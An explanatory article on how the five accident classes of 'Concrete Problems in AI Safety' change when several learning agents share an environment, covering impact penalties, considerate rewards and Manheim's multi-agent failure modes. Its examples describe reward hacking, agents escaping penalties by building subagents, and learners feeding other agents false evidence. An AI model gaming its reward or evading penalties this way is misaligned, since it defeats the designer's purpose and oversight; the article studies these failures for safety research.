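# The five AI accident classes of 2016 when several learning agents interact

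## The five accident classes and what other learning agents change

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) named five classes of accident, in which a machine learning system causes harm that nobody intended: side effects, reward hacking, failures of scalable oversight, unsafe exploration and distributional shift. Researchers still use the list. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) presents it as the classic statement of the modern safety problem, and *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a test suite for current models, uses headings that closely follow it. Nearly all the 2016 paper's examples, however, concern one learning system in an environment that does not learn. Learning systems increasingly share their environment with other learning systems, which changes each of the five classes.

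The classes are easiest to state for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The program is the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment (where the furniture stands, which floors are dirty), chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The action also moves the environment to a new state, usually with some randomness. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions: for every state, it gives each available action a probability. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards

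$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Researchers call this model a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Beyond the traditional uses in games and robotics, developers now apply reinforcement learning to large language models, as Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe, with rewards that come from human feedback or from answers a program can verify.

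### Accidents and their three origins

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of a machine learning system. The designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system produces harmful results that the designer did not expect. The paper separates accidents from security problems, where an adversary attacks a legitimate system, and from abuse, where an adversary uses a learning system to attack someone else. The difference is human intent, so harm that two learning systems do to each other counts as an accident if no person wanted it.

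"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts the five classes by where the design went wrong and illustrates each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

Two classes come from a wrong objective. Even a perfect learner with unlimited data would behave badly, because the harmful behaviour scores best. One of them, the side effect, is harm to parts of the environment that the objective ignores. If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for that, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything the robot might damage. The designer meant something closer to "move the box, subject to common sense about the rest of the room."

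Reward hacking means scoring high on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes can shut off its camera, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans can make messes to clean. If the designer notices that clean offices use a lot of bleach and rewards bleach use as a proxy (a measurable stand-in) for cleanliness, the robot may pour bleach down the drain. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formally defines a reward function as hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward, and describes reward hacking as a practical problem that engineers face daily. In one of its examples, a drone rewarded for coverage hovers near users while its battery drains dangerously. Reward hacking differs from side effects, which occur when the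 score leaves out something that matters, such as the vase. In the bleach example, the score does include bleach use, but bleach use stops tracking cleanliness once the robot is rewarded for it.

An objective can also be right but take too much time or effort to evaluate often. Scalable oversight is the problem of keeping behaviour right under that limit. The ideal measure for the robot might be how satisfied the office's occupants would be after inspecting the result for several hours. No one can do that for every training example, so training relies on signals that are easier to obtain, such as whether people look pleased or whether any dirt is visible. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside stray phones. Asking people whether they have lost something would help, but they will answer only so many questions. To study the problem, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes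 a set-up in which the agent gets its reward on only a small share of episodes, 10% in the simplest suggested experiment, but is judged on all of them. The paper also points out that relying on easier signals aggravates the two classes above, since a thorough inspection would catch the broken vase or the hidden mess.

The remaining two classes come from the learning process. Here the objective is correct, but the agent acts on too little data, on badly chosen data or with too simple a model. Every learner has to explore by trying actions that look worse than the best one it has found so far. Safe exploration means doing this without serious or irreversible harm. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Common exploration methods do not distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones. Epsilon-greedy, for example, picks a random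 action some fraction of the time. A bad action only loses points in a video game, but it may make a robot helicopter hit the ground.

Distributional shift is a difference between the conditions an agent was trained in and those it meets later. A harsh cleaning fluid that worked on a factory floor can ruin an office, and a robot that has never met a pet may try to wash one with soap. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that a system under shift should often perform well and should detect when it is performing badly. Detection matters because these errors tend to be silent. The paper describes first-hand experience with speech recognition systems that were trained on clean recordings and failed on noisy ones while reporting high confidence.

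### Other agents in the 2016 paper

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions other agents in scattered remarks, mostly while discussing remedies. It treats avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, which people care about more. These are harms that an agent's actions cause to others and that its own objective leaves out. On this view, a change to the office is bad because it harms someone's interests, and a change that everyone likes needs no prevention. The agent would need a model of the interests of everyone around it. The paper points to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine and a person work together toward the person's goals, but describes practical systems with a rich enough model as a long way off. It also notes that a crude penalty on all change would make an agent resist the actions of other agents.

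To counter reward hacking, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed turning the reward function into an agent. Normally the reward function is static, and a powerful learner searches it for weaknesses. A reward agent could search too, for situations that the learner rates highly and a human rates low. The paper compared this idea to generative adversarial networks, pairs of neural networks that train against each other. The proposal is demanding because the checking agent must be more powerful, in a sense the paper called "somewhat subtle", than the agent it checks.

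*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) also discusses delegation, in the form of hierarchical reinforcement learning. A top-level agent issues a few abstract instructions, and sub-agents carry them out for an artificial reward set by the agent above them. The paper presents this method as a route to scalable oversight because the sub-agents receive frequent feedback even when the real reward is rare. A footnote adds that sub-agents may take actions that do not serve the top-level agent's goals, just as the top-level agent may not serve the human's. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) makes a closely parallel argument about language-model agents. It uses the economic term "agency loss" for what a delegating party loses when its delegate has different goals and private information.

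Other agents thus appear in the 2016 discussion mainly as people to protect or as tools for the designer. Only the footnote treats a second learner as a source of accidents. On distributional shift, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions settings where conditions keep drifting while the system learns, but for simplicity it considers only one training distribution and one test distribution.

Early experiments had the same gap. For *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built eight kinds of test world on grids of at most ten by ten cells, several of them for classes on the 2016 list. Each world has a reward that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that scores what the designer really wants. The team explained that they left out multi-agent problems because these were harder to specify as gridworlds, not because they considered them unimportant. A year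 later, *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) offered an early classification of multi-agent failures and criticized safety researchers for paying them little attention. More recent work, such as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), starts from entirely different categories: miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

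### Two robots and the Markov game

Suppose the office gets a second cleaning robot. Robots A and B each have their own camera, policy and reward, and both keep learning while they work. They share the floors, furniture, electrical outlets and one supply cupboard. Each robot is the other's co-learner, meaning another agent that learns in the same environment at the same time.

A Markov decision process can include other agents, such as robot B, only as part of the environment, and therefore only with fixed behaviour, as Littman (1994) pointed out in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. He adopted a wider model from game theory, the Markov game. Shapley (1953) had introduced it as the stochastic game in *Stochastic Games*, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit him with the first general dynamic model of a game.

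In a Markov game all agents observe the state and act at the same time. The next state depends on the current state and on the whole combination of actions, and each agent $i$ receives its own reward $R^i$. The joint policy is the combination of all the agents' policies. If the agents choose independently once they have seen the state, the probability of a combination of actions $a=(a^1,\dots,a^N)$ is a product:

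$$\pi(a\mid s)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi^i(a^i\mid s).$$

The long-run reward that agent $i$ can expect from state $s$, in the notation of Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, is

$$V^i_{\pi^i,\pi^{-i}}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R^i(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],$$

where $\pi^{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone else. That second subscript is what separates the model from the single-agent one, because agent $i$'s success now depends on policies it does not control. The number of combinations also grows fast. With ten possible actions each, two robots have a hundred joint actions and six robots have a million.

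With several learning agents, how good a policy is depends on the other players, as Littman showed with a toy version of two-player soccer on a four-by-five grid. He trained one policy with Q-learning, a standard single-agent method, against an opponent that moved at random. It won 99.4% of its games against that opponent and 26.1% against a simple hand-written one. Littman then froze the policy and trained a challenger specifically to beat it, and the policy won none of 5,500 games against that challenger. Two policies from a method designed for the worst possible opponent won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games against their own challengers, short of the even score that the method should reach in a fair game.

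The type of game depends on how the agents' rewards relate. In a common-interest game, whatever raises one agent's payoff raises the others'. The two robots play such a game if both receive the same reward, such as the number of clean rooms at the end of the day. In a zero-sum game, the rewards always add to zero, so with two agents, one's gain is the other's loss. This would hold if each robot's reward were its own count of cleaned messes minus the other's. Mixed-motive games lie between these extremes. If each robot earns reward for the messes it removes itself, as might happen when two suppliers each lease a robot to the office, both gain from a clear corridor but compete for the same spill.

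The prisoner's dilemma is the standard small example of mixed motives. In the version in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), two suspects each choose to confess or lie. If both lie, each serves two years, and if both confess, each serves seven. If only one confesses, that one serves one year and the other serves eight. Confessing shortens a suspect's own sentence whatever the other does, so both confess and serve seven years, even though each would serve only two if both lied. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

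In the prisoner's dilemma, each suspect optimises correctly, yet both end up worse off than if they had both stayed silent. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) concludes from this that making each agent safe is not enough to make a group of them safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar result in a formal model of agents that send each other messages. It finds that safety is not compositional, meaning that a system made of safe parts is not necessarily safe.

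Mixed motives are probably the normal case. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) considers all 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the outcomes, and finds some common interest in the overwhelming majority. Machine learning research has focused more on zero-sum games such as chess, Go and poker, partly because the two-player versions are much easier to analyse. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman looked back on his decision to treat only the zero-sum case and doubted whether the general case "can be meaningfully solved." Theory is therefore weakest for the kind of game that two leased robots would play.

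### Non-stationarity and self-play

From robot A's side, robot B is part of how the office behaves. Let $P(s'\mid s,a,b)$ be the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ when A takes action $a$ and B takes action $b$. Robot A controls only $a$, so the odds it faces are an average over B's policy:

$$P_A(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \pi_B(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

When B learns, $\pi_B$ changes, and $P_A$ can change with it even if the office itself, $P$, stays the same. Say A has learned to carry a full bucket down the corridor, because B mops there on only one morning in ten and the floor is otherwise dry. Then B learns that mopping the corridor early earns a high reward, and does so on eight mornings in ten. A's chance of meeting a wet floor rises from 10% to 80%, although A's policy hasn't changed.

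This is non-stationarity, a change in one agent's learning problem caused by the others changing their behaviour. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stresses that the change comes from the other agents' structured learning, not from easily approximated noise. The agents can also keep adapting to each other. Robot A's switch to a new route alters the conditions for B, and B's response then alters the conditions for A. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that such mutual adaptation may never end.

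Standard proofs that a learner will settle on a good policy assume a stationary environment. Non-stationarity removes that guarantee, but this does not prove that harm will result. According to Zhang, Yang and Başar, agents that learn as if alone may fail to converge, yet they often perform satisfactorily in practice.

Self-play makes deliberate use of a changing opponent by training an agent against or alongside copies or earlier versions of itself, so that the opposition improves as the agent does. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, its system for the video game Dota 2, this way and without any human game data. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the system played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past ones. Playing past versions was meant to prevent what the developers called strategy collapse, in which an agent forgets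 how to play against other opponents because it needs only a narrow set of tricks to beat its immediate predecessor. One developer controls every learner in self-play, but the two leased robots have no common developer, and each may meet another learning agent unlike any in its training.

For each of the five classes, robot B changes something different:

| Class | Origin of the accident | What the second learning robot changes |
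|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Wrong objective | Two actions that are harmless separately can do damage together, and the things A's objective ignores now include B's work. |
| Reward hacking | Wrong objective | B can help A to a high score that defeats the purpose, for example by leaving spills that A earns reward for wiping up. |
| Scalable oversight | Objective too costly to check often | A supervisor has to judge combinations of behaviour and trace which robot caused what, although one robot might also serve as a cheap check on the other. |
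| Safe exploration | Faulty learning process | The danger of an unfamiliar action depends on what the other robot is trying at the same moment. |
| Distributional shift | Faulty learning process | The conditions A meets keep moving away from those of its training because B keeps learning, even in an unchanged office. |

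## Theory: objectives that fail only when agents act together

Nobody can list everything a robot might damage, so a designer may prefer to penalise change in general. An impact penalty is an extra term in the reward that charges the agent for altering its environment. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the resulting reward as

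$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $s'$ is a baseline state to compare the actual state with, $d$ measures how far the two differ, and $\beta$ sets how much the difference counts. A robot with this reward goes round a vase, because the detour costs less than the penalty for breaking it. It still breaks eggs if its task is to make an omelette, because the task reward outweighs the penalty.

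If the robot is the only source of change, the obvious baselines work reasonably well. When other agents also act, the baseline determines whose changes the robot is penalized for.

### Distance from the starting state

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state, $s'_t=s_0$. As Amodei and colleagues warned, an agent with this penalty resists other agents' changes, because $d$ compares two states without recording who caused the difference. If robot B moves ten chairs into the meeting room, robot A's penalty rises by the same amount as if A had moved them, and A can lower it by carrying the chairs back.

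Krakovna and colleagues reproduced this in a small gridworld. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and the route takes the same number of steps whether or not the agent pushes the dish off the belt. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is interference with the meal, an agent without any penalty scored 0.8. Agents given either of two penalties with the starting-state baseline scored 0. One penalty was relative reachability, the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state. The other was attainable utility, the average change in the reward the agent could still earn under a set of other reward functions. These agents stopped the person from eating the sushi because eating it is irreversible.

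The sushi eater follows one fixed rule. Two learning robots with different tasks and this same penalty would probably fare worse, because each could lower its penalty by undoing the other's work.

### Comparison with doing nothing

An inaction baseline replaces the starting state with the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the meal adds nothing to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues' agents reached nearly the best possible score with this baseline.

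In a Markov game, however, "Robot A does nothing" doesn't determine a state unless robot B's actions are also specified. Suppose the supply cupboard holds ten bottles of cleaning fluid and each robot uses four a day, leaving two at the end of the day. If A had stood idle and B had kept to its own rooms, six bottles would remain, so A's impact is four bottles. If B had instead learned to clean A's rooms as well, it would have used eight bottles and left two, so A's impact is zero for the same behaviour.

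People also respond to inaction. A commenter on *overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, pointed out that if an AI system did nothing, people would plausibly conclude that the design had failed and try another variant. The baseline world would then contain a replacement system with effects of its own. Krakovna and colleagues could avoid this question because their agent had a perfect model of what happens after inaction. Such a model is simple for a conveyor belt and one diner, but for a co-learner it would have to predict what the other agent will learn.

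The inaction baseline has another flaw, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. An agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt that would have carried it to destruction. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back to match that outcome. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, observe that undoing a change made long ago may cause severe harm, because other agents or people may have made decisions based on it.

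The usual remedy is a stepwise baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this baseline. Because the counterfactual covers only one step, the designer has to predict less of B's behaviour. But damage can come later, as when an agent puts a vase on a belt and the vase breaks two steps afterwards. To catch delayed damage, the designer has to simulate the future from both the actual state and the baseline state with the agent idle, which again requires predicting B's behaviour.

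Inaction can also be dangerous, as when a car's driving system stops steering on a highway. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) give that example in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They also describe a problem with sensitive environments, where any ordinary action changes a great deal. A strong penalty keeps the agent from acting, and a weak one lets it cause harm, because the penalty doesn't distinguish harm from harmless disturbance. Another learning agent may well create such sensitivity, because a small change in what A does can alter what B learns.

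### Who pays for a response, and for joint damage

*Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* describes a trade-off that any impact penalty faces when others respond to the agent. For example, a machine pushes a vase to the left, and a person then decides to break it, which was possible only because of the push. Penalizing the machine for the person's decision gives it a reason to restrict what people can do, while not penalizing it gives it a reason to get people to do its damage for it. The post found no way to separate manipulation from ordinary influence without a value judgement. A commenter doubted that the penalty would lead the machine to restrict people, since restricting them is a large effect that the penalty should catch. The reply was that it was unclear how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without encouraging offsetting. The same trade-off arises when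 robot B responds to robot A, and B's responses include everything it learns from A.

Penalties for damage can go wrong when agents cause the damage jointly, even if no agent responds to another. Suppose a wooden floor warps only if two robots mop it on the same morning, and both do. Each robot compares the result with a world in which it alone stayed idle and finds that it caused all the damage, so their penalties add up to twice the value of the floor. If one mopping is enough to warp the floor and both robots mop anyway, each finds that the floor would have warped without it because the other mopped, so neither is penalized.

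Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar gap for a single agent: on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so a driving agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. For several agents, the Alignment Forum post suggests something like the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint result by averaging each participant's contribution over every order in which they could have joined. It would assign each robot half the damage in both floor examples. But calculating it requires knowing the result of every combination of robots, and the number of combinations doubles with each robot added.

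Relative reachability and attainable utility, as measures of deviation, also leave out other agents because they track only what the penalised agent itself could still do. If robot A keeps the only cupboard key, A can still reach every state of the office, so its penalty is small even though B can no longer get supplies. Naiff and Goel also report that an agent can escape a penalty on gaining ability by building another agent, a subagent, that gains the ability instead. This works because the penalty applies only to the first agent's own ability.

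### Adding other agents' expected future to the reward

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, took up the remark of 2016 that side effects matter because they harm someone's interests. They put those interests into the reward. In their basic set-up, one agent learns and acts alone until it reaches a terminal state, where its task ends, and then others use the environment. The agent's reward is

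$$r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s')=\begin{cases}\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal}\\[4pt] \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\displaystyle\sum_{V\in\mathcal V}P(V)\,V(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal.}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's own task reward. Each $V$ is a value function, which gives the future reward someone can expect from state $s'$, and $P(V)$ is the probability that it is the right one. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, which the team calls caring coefficients, set how much the agent's own reward and others' future reward count. If $\alpha_2=0$, the agent ignores everyone else.

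To use the formula, the agent needs a finite list of possible value functions with a probability for each, and the other agents must follow fixed policies. It need not know how many others exist or which actions they can take. Alamdari and colleagues did not settle how to obtain a realistic list, but suggested observation, simulation or crowdsourcing. They warned that a wrong list may lead a designer to believe that a policy protects others when it doesn't. Differences in reward scale are also a problem, because an agent whose rewards run into the thousands will outweigh one whose rewards run from 0 to 1.

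Other ways of combining the value functions reflect different ideas of harm. In one example, an agent plays with a doll and must leave it somewhere for the agents that come next. Under the average in the formula above, it leaves the doll close to most of them. If only the worst-off agent counts, it leaves the doll where the longest walk to it is as short as possible. A third version replaces $V(s')$ with $\min(V(s'),V(s_0))$, so that the agent loses reward for making others worse off than at the start but gains none for making them better off. It then leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would hurt one of the others. This version brings back the starting state as a baseline, which causes no problem while nobody else acts, but if others were acting at the same time, the agent would again lose reward for losses they caused.

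For agents that do act at the same time, Alamdari and colleagues replace value functions with reward functions. The learning agent receives, at every step, its own reward plus a weighted share of what the others probably earned:

$$r_{\text{sim}}=\alpha_1 r_1+\sum_i\alpha_i\sum_j P(r_{ij})\,r^{(i)}_j .$$

They tested this in a gridworld with two agents and one key. Each agent must collect wood and a hammer, fetch the key, enter a factory, make a box and leave. Every step costs one point, and an agent that never gets the key loses a further 100. Only the first agent learns. The second follows a hand-written rule. With $\alpha_1=1$, the outcome depends on the weight $\alpha_2$ that the first agent gives to the second:

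| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| between about 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

When the first agent gives very little weight to the second agent's points, it leaves with the key in its pocket. Returning the key loses it one point and saves the second agent 90, so it returns the key at any weight above 1/90. That small weight is enough to bring the whole improvement in the agents' total. Above a weight of 1, the first agent lets the second go first, giving up eight points so that the second gains eight, which changes who waits but not the total.

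In the last row, the first agent waits until the second has used and returned the key, which works because the second agent's fixed rule is to always pick it up. If both agents followed the waiting policy, neither would ever make a box. This doesn't prove that two considerate learners would reach that deadlock, but the method's guarantees don't rule it out. If both agents were learning, the list of value functions would also go out of date during training. Alamdari and colleagues say that multi-agent learning was not their purpose. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to systems that serve people with different values and kept the assumption of fixed policies.

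Related proposals require other kinds of knowledge. The same group's version with "options" rewards the agent for leaving the environment in a state from which others can still start their tasks, such as a kitchen that still has milk. This requires a list of tasks and their starting conditions, but not how much each task is worth. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) doesn't require the others' reward functions. Its method assumes that others have the same kinds of reward as the agent, so the agent will misjudge anyone with different needs. An agent can also do harm by changing what others believe. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith extended an existing method to avoid some of these effects in *Epistemic Side Effects* (2023), but they regard the general problem as unsolved. It seems especially relevant to co-learners, because they learn from what they observe.

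### Manheim's five modes of multi-agent failure

All these methods try to repair an objective that leaves other agents out. An objective can also include the right things and track its purpose well, but fail when several agents pursue it at once. David Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* analyses this problem. In its models, each agent $i$ has a goal $G_i$ but optimises a metric $M_i$, an imperfect proxy for that goal. The agents do not coordinate and know nothing about each other in advance.

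Manheim defines a multi-agent optimisation failure as a case in which an agent that could do well in some circumstances behaves in a way that harms its own outcome because of what other agents do. The definition is narrower than the everyday idea of an accident because the failing agent must harm its own goal. It doesn't apply if two robots break a vase that neither one's goal includes. It is also broader in that it covers deliberate attacks, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set aside as a matter of security.

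**Accidental steering** occurs when several agents together change a system in a way that at least one of them did not anticipate, pushing it to a point where a proxy stops working. In Manheim's first toy model, the metric follows the goal up to a level $a$, and beyond $a$, further optimisation harms the goal. Agent $i$ can push the metric by $\alpha_i$. Each $\alpha_i$ is smaller than $a$, but their sum is larger, so the agents can cause the failure together but not alone.

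His second toy model has a catastrophic threshold $T$. Each agent sees and controls only its own variable $x_i$:

$$M_i=x_i,\qquad G_i=\begin{cases}a+\sum_j x_j & \text{if }\sum_j x_j\le T\\[2pt] a-\sum_j x_j & \text{if }\sum_j x_j>T.\end{cases}$$

One of Manheim's examples is fishing in several regions. Each fleet sees only its local catch, and the whole fish population collapses once the combined catch passes a threshold. Suppose three agents each have a metric of 3, the threshold is 10 and, for illustration, the constant $a$ is 20. Each agent can raise its metric to 4.

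| Agents that raise their metric | Combined total | Shared goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 29 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 |

If all three agents do so, every metric improves by a third, but the shared goal falls from 29 to 8. If only one agent makes the change, the goal rises from 29 to 30, so all three changes would pass careful testing of each agent by itself. The outcome counts as reward hacking, although no agent has found a loophole. No single agent is at fault either, because any one of the three increases would have been harmless alone.

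The collapse depends on what the agents optimise and what they can see. When each agent optimises its own metric, raising that metric is its best choice whatever the others do. If the agents could see the total and optimised the shared goal, the stable outcomes would be the three in which exactly one agent raises its metric, and they would still have to settle which one. Manheim also cites a real case of runaway interaction, in which two pricing programs drove up the price of a biology book on Amazon.

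**Coordination failure** occurs when agents with compatible goals clash. In the toy model, agents with limited funds bid for shares of a fixed resource, and each receives a share in proportion to its bid. They need their remaining funds to exploit that share. If two agents have 10 units each and both bid 1, each gets half the resource and keeps 9 units to exploit it. If both bid 6, each still gets half but keeps only 4. In a second version, the agents have identical goals and still overspend. Manheim's example is research funding, where time spent competing for grants is lost to research.

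**Adversarial optimisation** requires an opponent that knows where the victim's model is weak. In "goal poisoning", the victim wants a high true value $x$ but sees only a reading $X$, which is $x$ plus noise. The amount of noise depends on a factor $y$ that the victim ignores. The opponent wants $x$ to be low and sees both $X$ and $y$. It steers the victim towards noisy cases, so the victim picks readings that are high by chance. In "optimisation theft", the victim uses the metric $M_V=G_V+X$, and the opponent then chooses its own metric, $M_O=G_O\cdot X$, where $G_V$ and $G_O$ are their respective goals. If $X$ is negative as often as positive, a high $M_O$ does not indicate a high $G_O$. Once the victim has selected states where $X$ is high, $M_O$ rises with $G_O$, so the victim's effort helps the opponent pursue its goal. Manheim's human example is the energy company Enron, which legally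 timed maintenance of its plants to manipulate prices that an optimising system set by known rules.

**Input spoofing and filtering** corrupts the evidence from which the victim learns. In the toy model, the victim builds its picture of the world from public data and acts on that picture. An opponent can fabricate events, as with false product reviews. If the victim chooses which data to collect, the opponent can plant bait that looks informative. The opponent can also hide true events, as traders do by moving transactions to private venues, which distorts the victim's picture without adding false data.

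In **goal co-option**, the most direct mode, the opponent controls the computer the victim runs on or something else the victim relies on. The opponent can then rewrite the victim's reward function, alter its output in transit, or change the data and labels it learns from.

The last three modes can also be accidents, although they look like security problems. The opponent may be a learning system whose designer asked only for a high score, and which learns on its own that giving a neighbour false evidence raises that score.

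### Whether such failures are unavoidable

Manheim argues that these failures are in some sense unavoidable. Any model of a moderately complex system simplifies it, so control based on that model is imperfect. Other agents are part of the system and have models of their own, which multiplies the complexity. Even without betting, Texas Hold'em poker has about 2.8 trillion possible deals with two players and 3.3 quadrillion with three. With betting, each player must also model how the others reason about those deals. The conditions for failure are therefore always present where complex agents interact without coordination.

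It is hard to dispute that every model leaves something out. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, likewise call incomplete models inevitable, yet they treat the resulting side effects as something an agent can learn to recognise and avoid. To conclude that these failures will happen, one must also assume that what the model leaves out is what matters. In the threshold example, an agent can know almost nothing about its neighbours. It needs only the total and the threshold, and with a suitable rule it needs neither.

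Manheim's concessions support the same conclusion. He cites a formal safety model for self-driving cars, which works because the physics of collisions is well understood. He describes the failures as "mitigable or avoidable if anticipated", and cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom for the view that people can limit the overuse of shared resources if they notice the conflict and can devise a reliable mechanism. He also writes that coordination can in general be considered impossible, and cites a 1973 theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. But that theorem is about voting schemes that people can manipulate by misreporting their preferences, and it doesn't show that every attempt to coordinate fails.

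Three kinds of remedy would each prevent the collapse in the threshold example, under conditions that the example makes easy to see.

- A limit of 10/3 per agent keeps the total at or below 10 whatever the agents learn. It wastes capacity if one agent has much more use for it than the others, and it fails when a fourth agent arrives with the same limit, since the total can then reach 13.3.
- Shared information lets each agent see that the total is 9 and that there is room for one more unit. If all three see this at the same moment and act on it, the total still goes to 12. The agents also need turns or reservations.
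- A price on the externality makes each agent pay for what its increase may cost the others. If all three gain 1 from raising their metric, a single fixed price stops either all of them or none. If they gain 1, 2 and 3, a price of 2.5 lets exactly one proceed and the total stops at 10. The caring coefficients of Alamdari and colleagues work as a price of this sort inside the agent's own reward.

Each remedy depends on somebody knowing that a threshold exists and roughly where it lies. Manheim's argument is strongest here, because people often identify such thresholds only after a failure. Agents can also exploit the mechanisms, for example by misreporting how much they would gain, and game theory offers protection against that only in some settings. Agents that settle for a good result rather than the best one are less likely to overshoot by accident, but Manheim does not consider this a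 defence against an opponent or against system-wide failures.

His claim therefore holds in the weak sense that a large enough population of uncoordinated agents will probably fail in some way that nobody anticipated. Any particular failure may still be preventable. Toy models can show how a failure is possible, but not how often real systems meet the conditions for it. The remedies of limits, shared totals and prices are better suited to accidental steering and coordination failure, where every agent would gain from a fix, than to an opponent that profits from the victim's mistakes and so has no reason to accept one.

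## Theory: exploration and distributional shift caused by co-learners

A robot with a perfect reward function can still do harm if it tries the wrong thing or relies on experience that no longer applies. These are the two classes of accident that come from the learning process, and co-learners make both harder to control.

### The effective environment

Robot A's odds were an average over robot B's policy. With any number of co-learners, the same average gives the environment that agent $i$ faces:

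$$P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

As before, $s$ and $s'$ are the current and next states, and $P$ is the fixed rule for how the office responds to everyone's actions. The agent's own action is $a_i$, and all the others choose the combination of actions $a_{-i}$ with probability $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)$.

If the others never learn, single-agent methods are enough, as *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) points out. If they do learn, their policies after update $k+1$ depend on the policies before it:

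$$\pi_{-i}^{(k+1)}=L\big(\pi_{-i}^{(k)},\pi_i^{(k)}\big),$$

where $L$ is their learning rule. Agent $i$'s own policy appears on the right because its actions influence the rewards from which the others learn. The shift therefore happens during training, before anyone deploys the agent somewhere new, and it is partly a response to the agent itself. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) models this as a chain of joint policies, each leading to the next, which a single agent can influence.

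Suppose robot A can reach the kitchen by a corridor or a back staircase. The corridor is five minutes faster than the stairs when dry, but ten minutes slower when wet. Robot B learns to mop the corridor early if A stays away, and late if A passes through every morning. While A uses the stairs, the corridor is usually wet, and whenever A tests it, A finds that the stairs are faster. If A used the corridor for a few weeks, B would switch to mopping late and the corridor would be faster.

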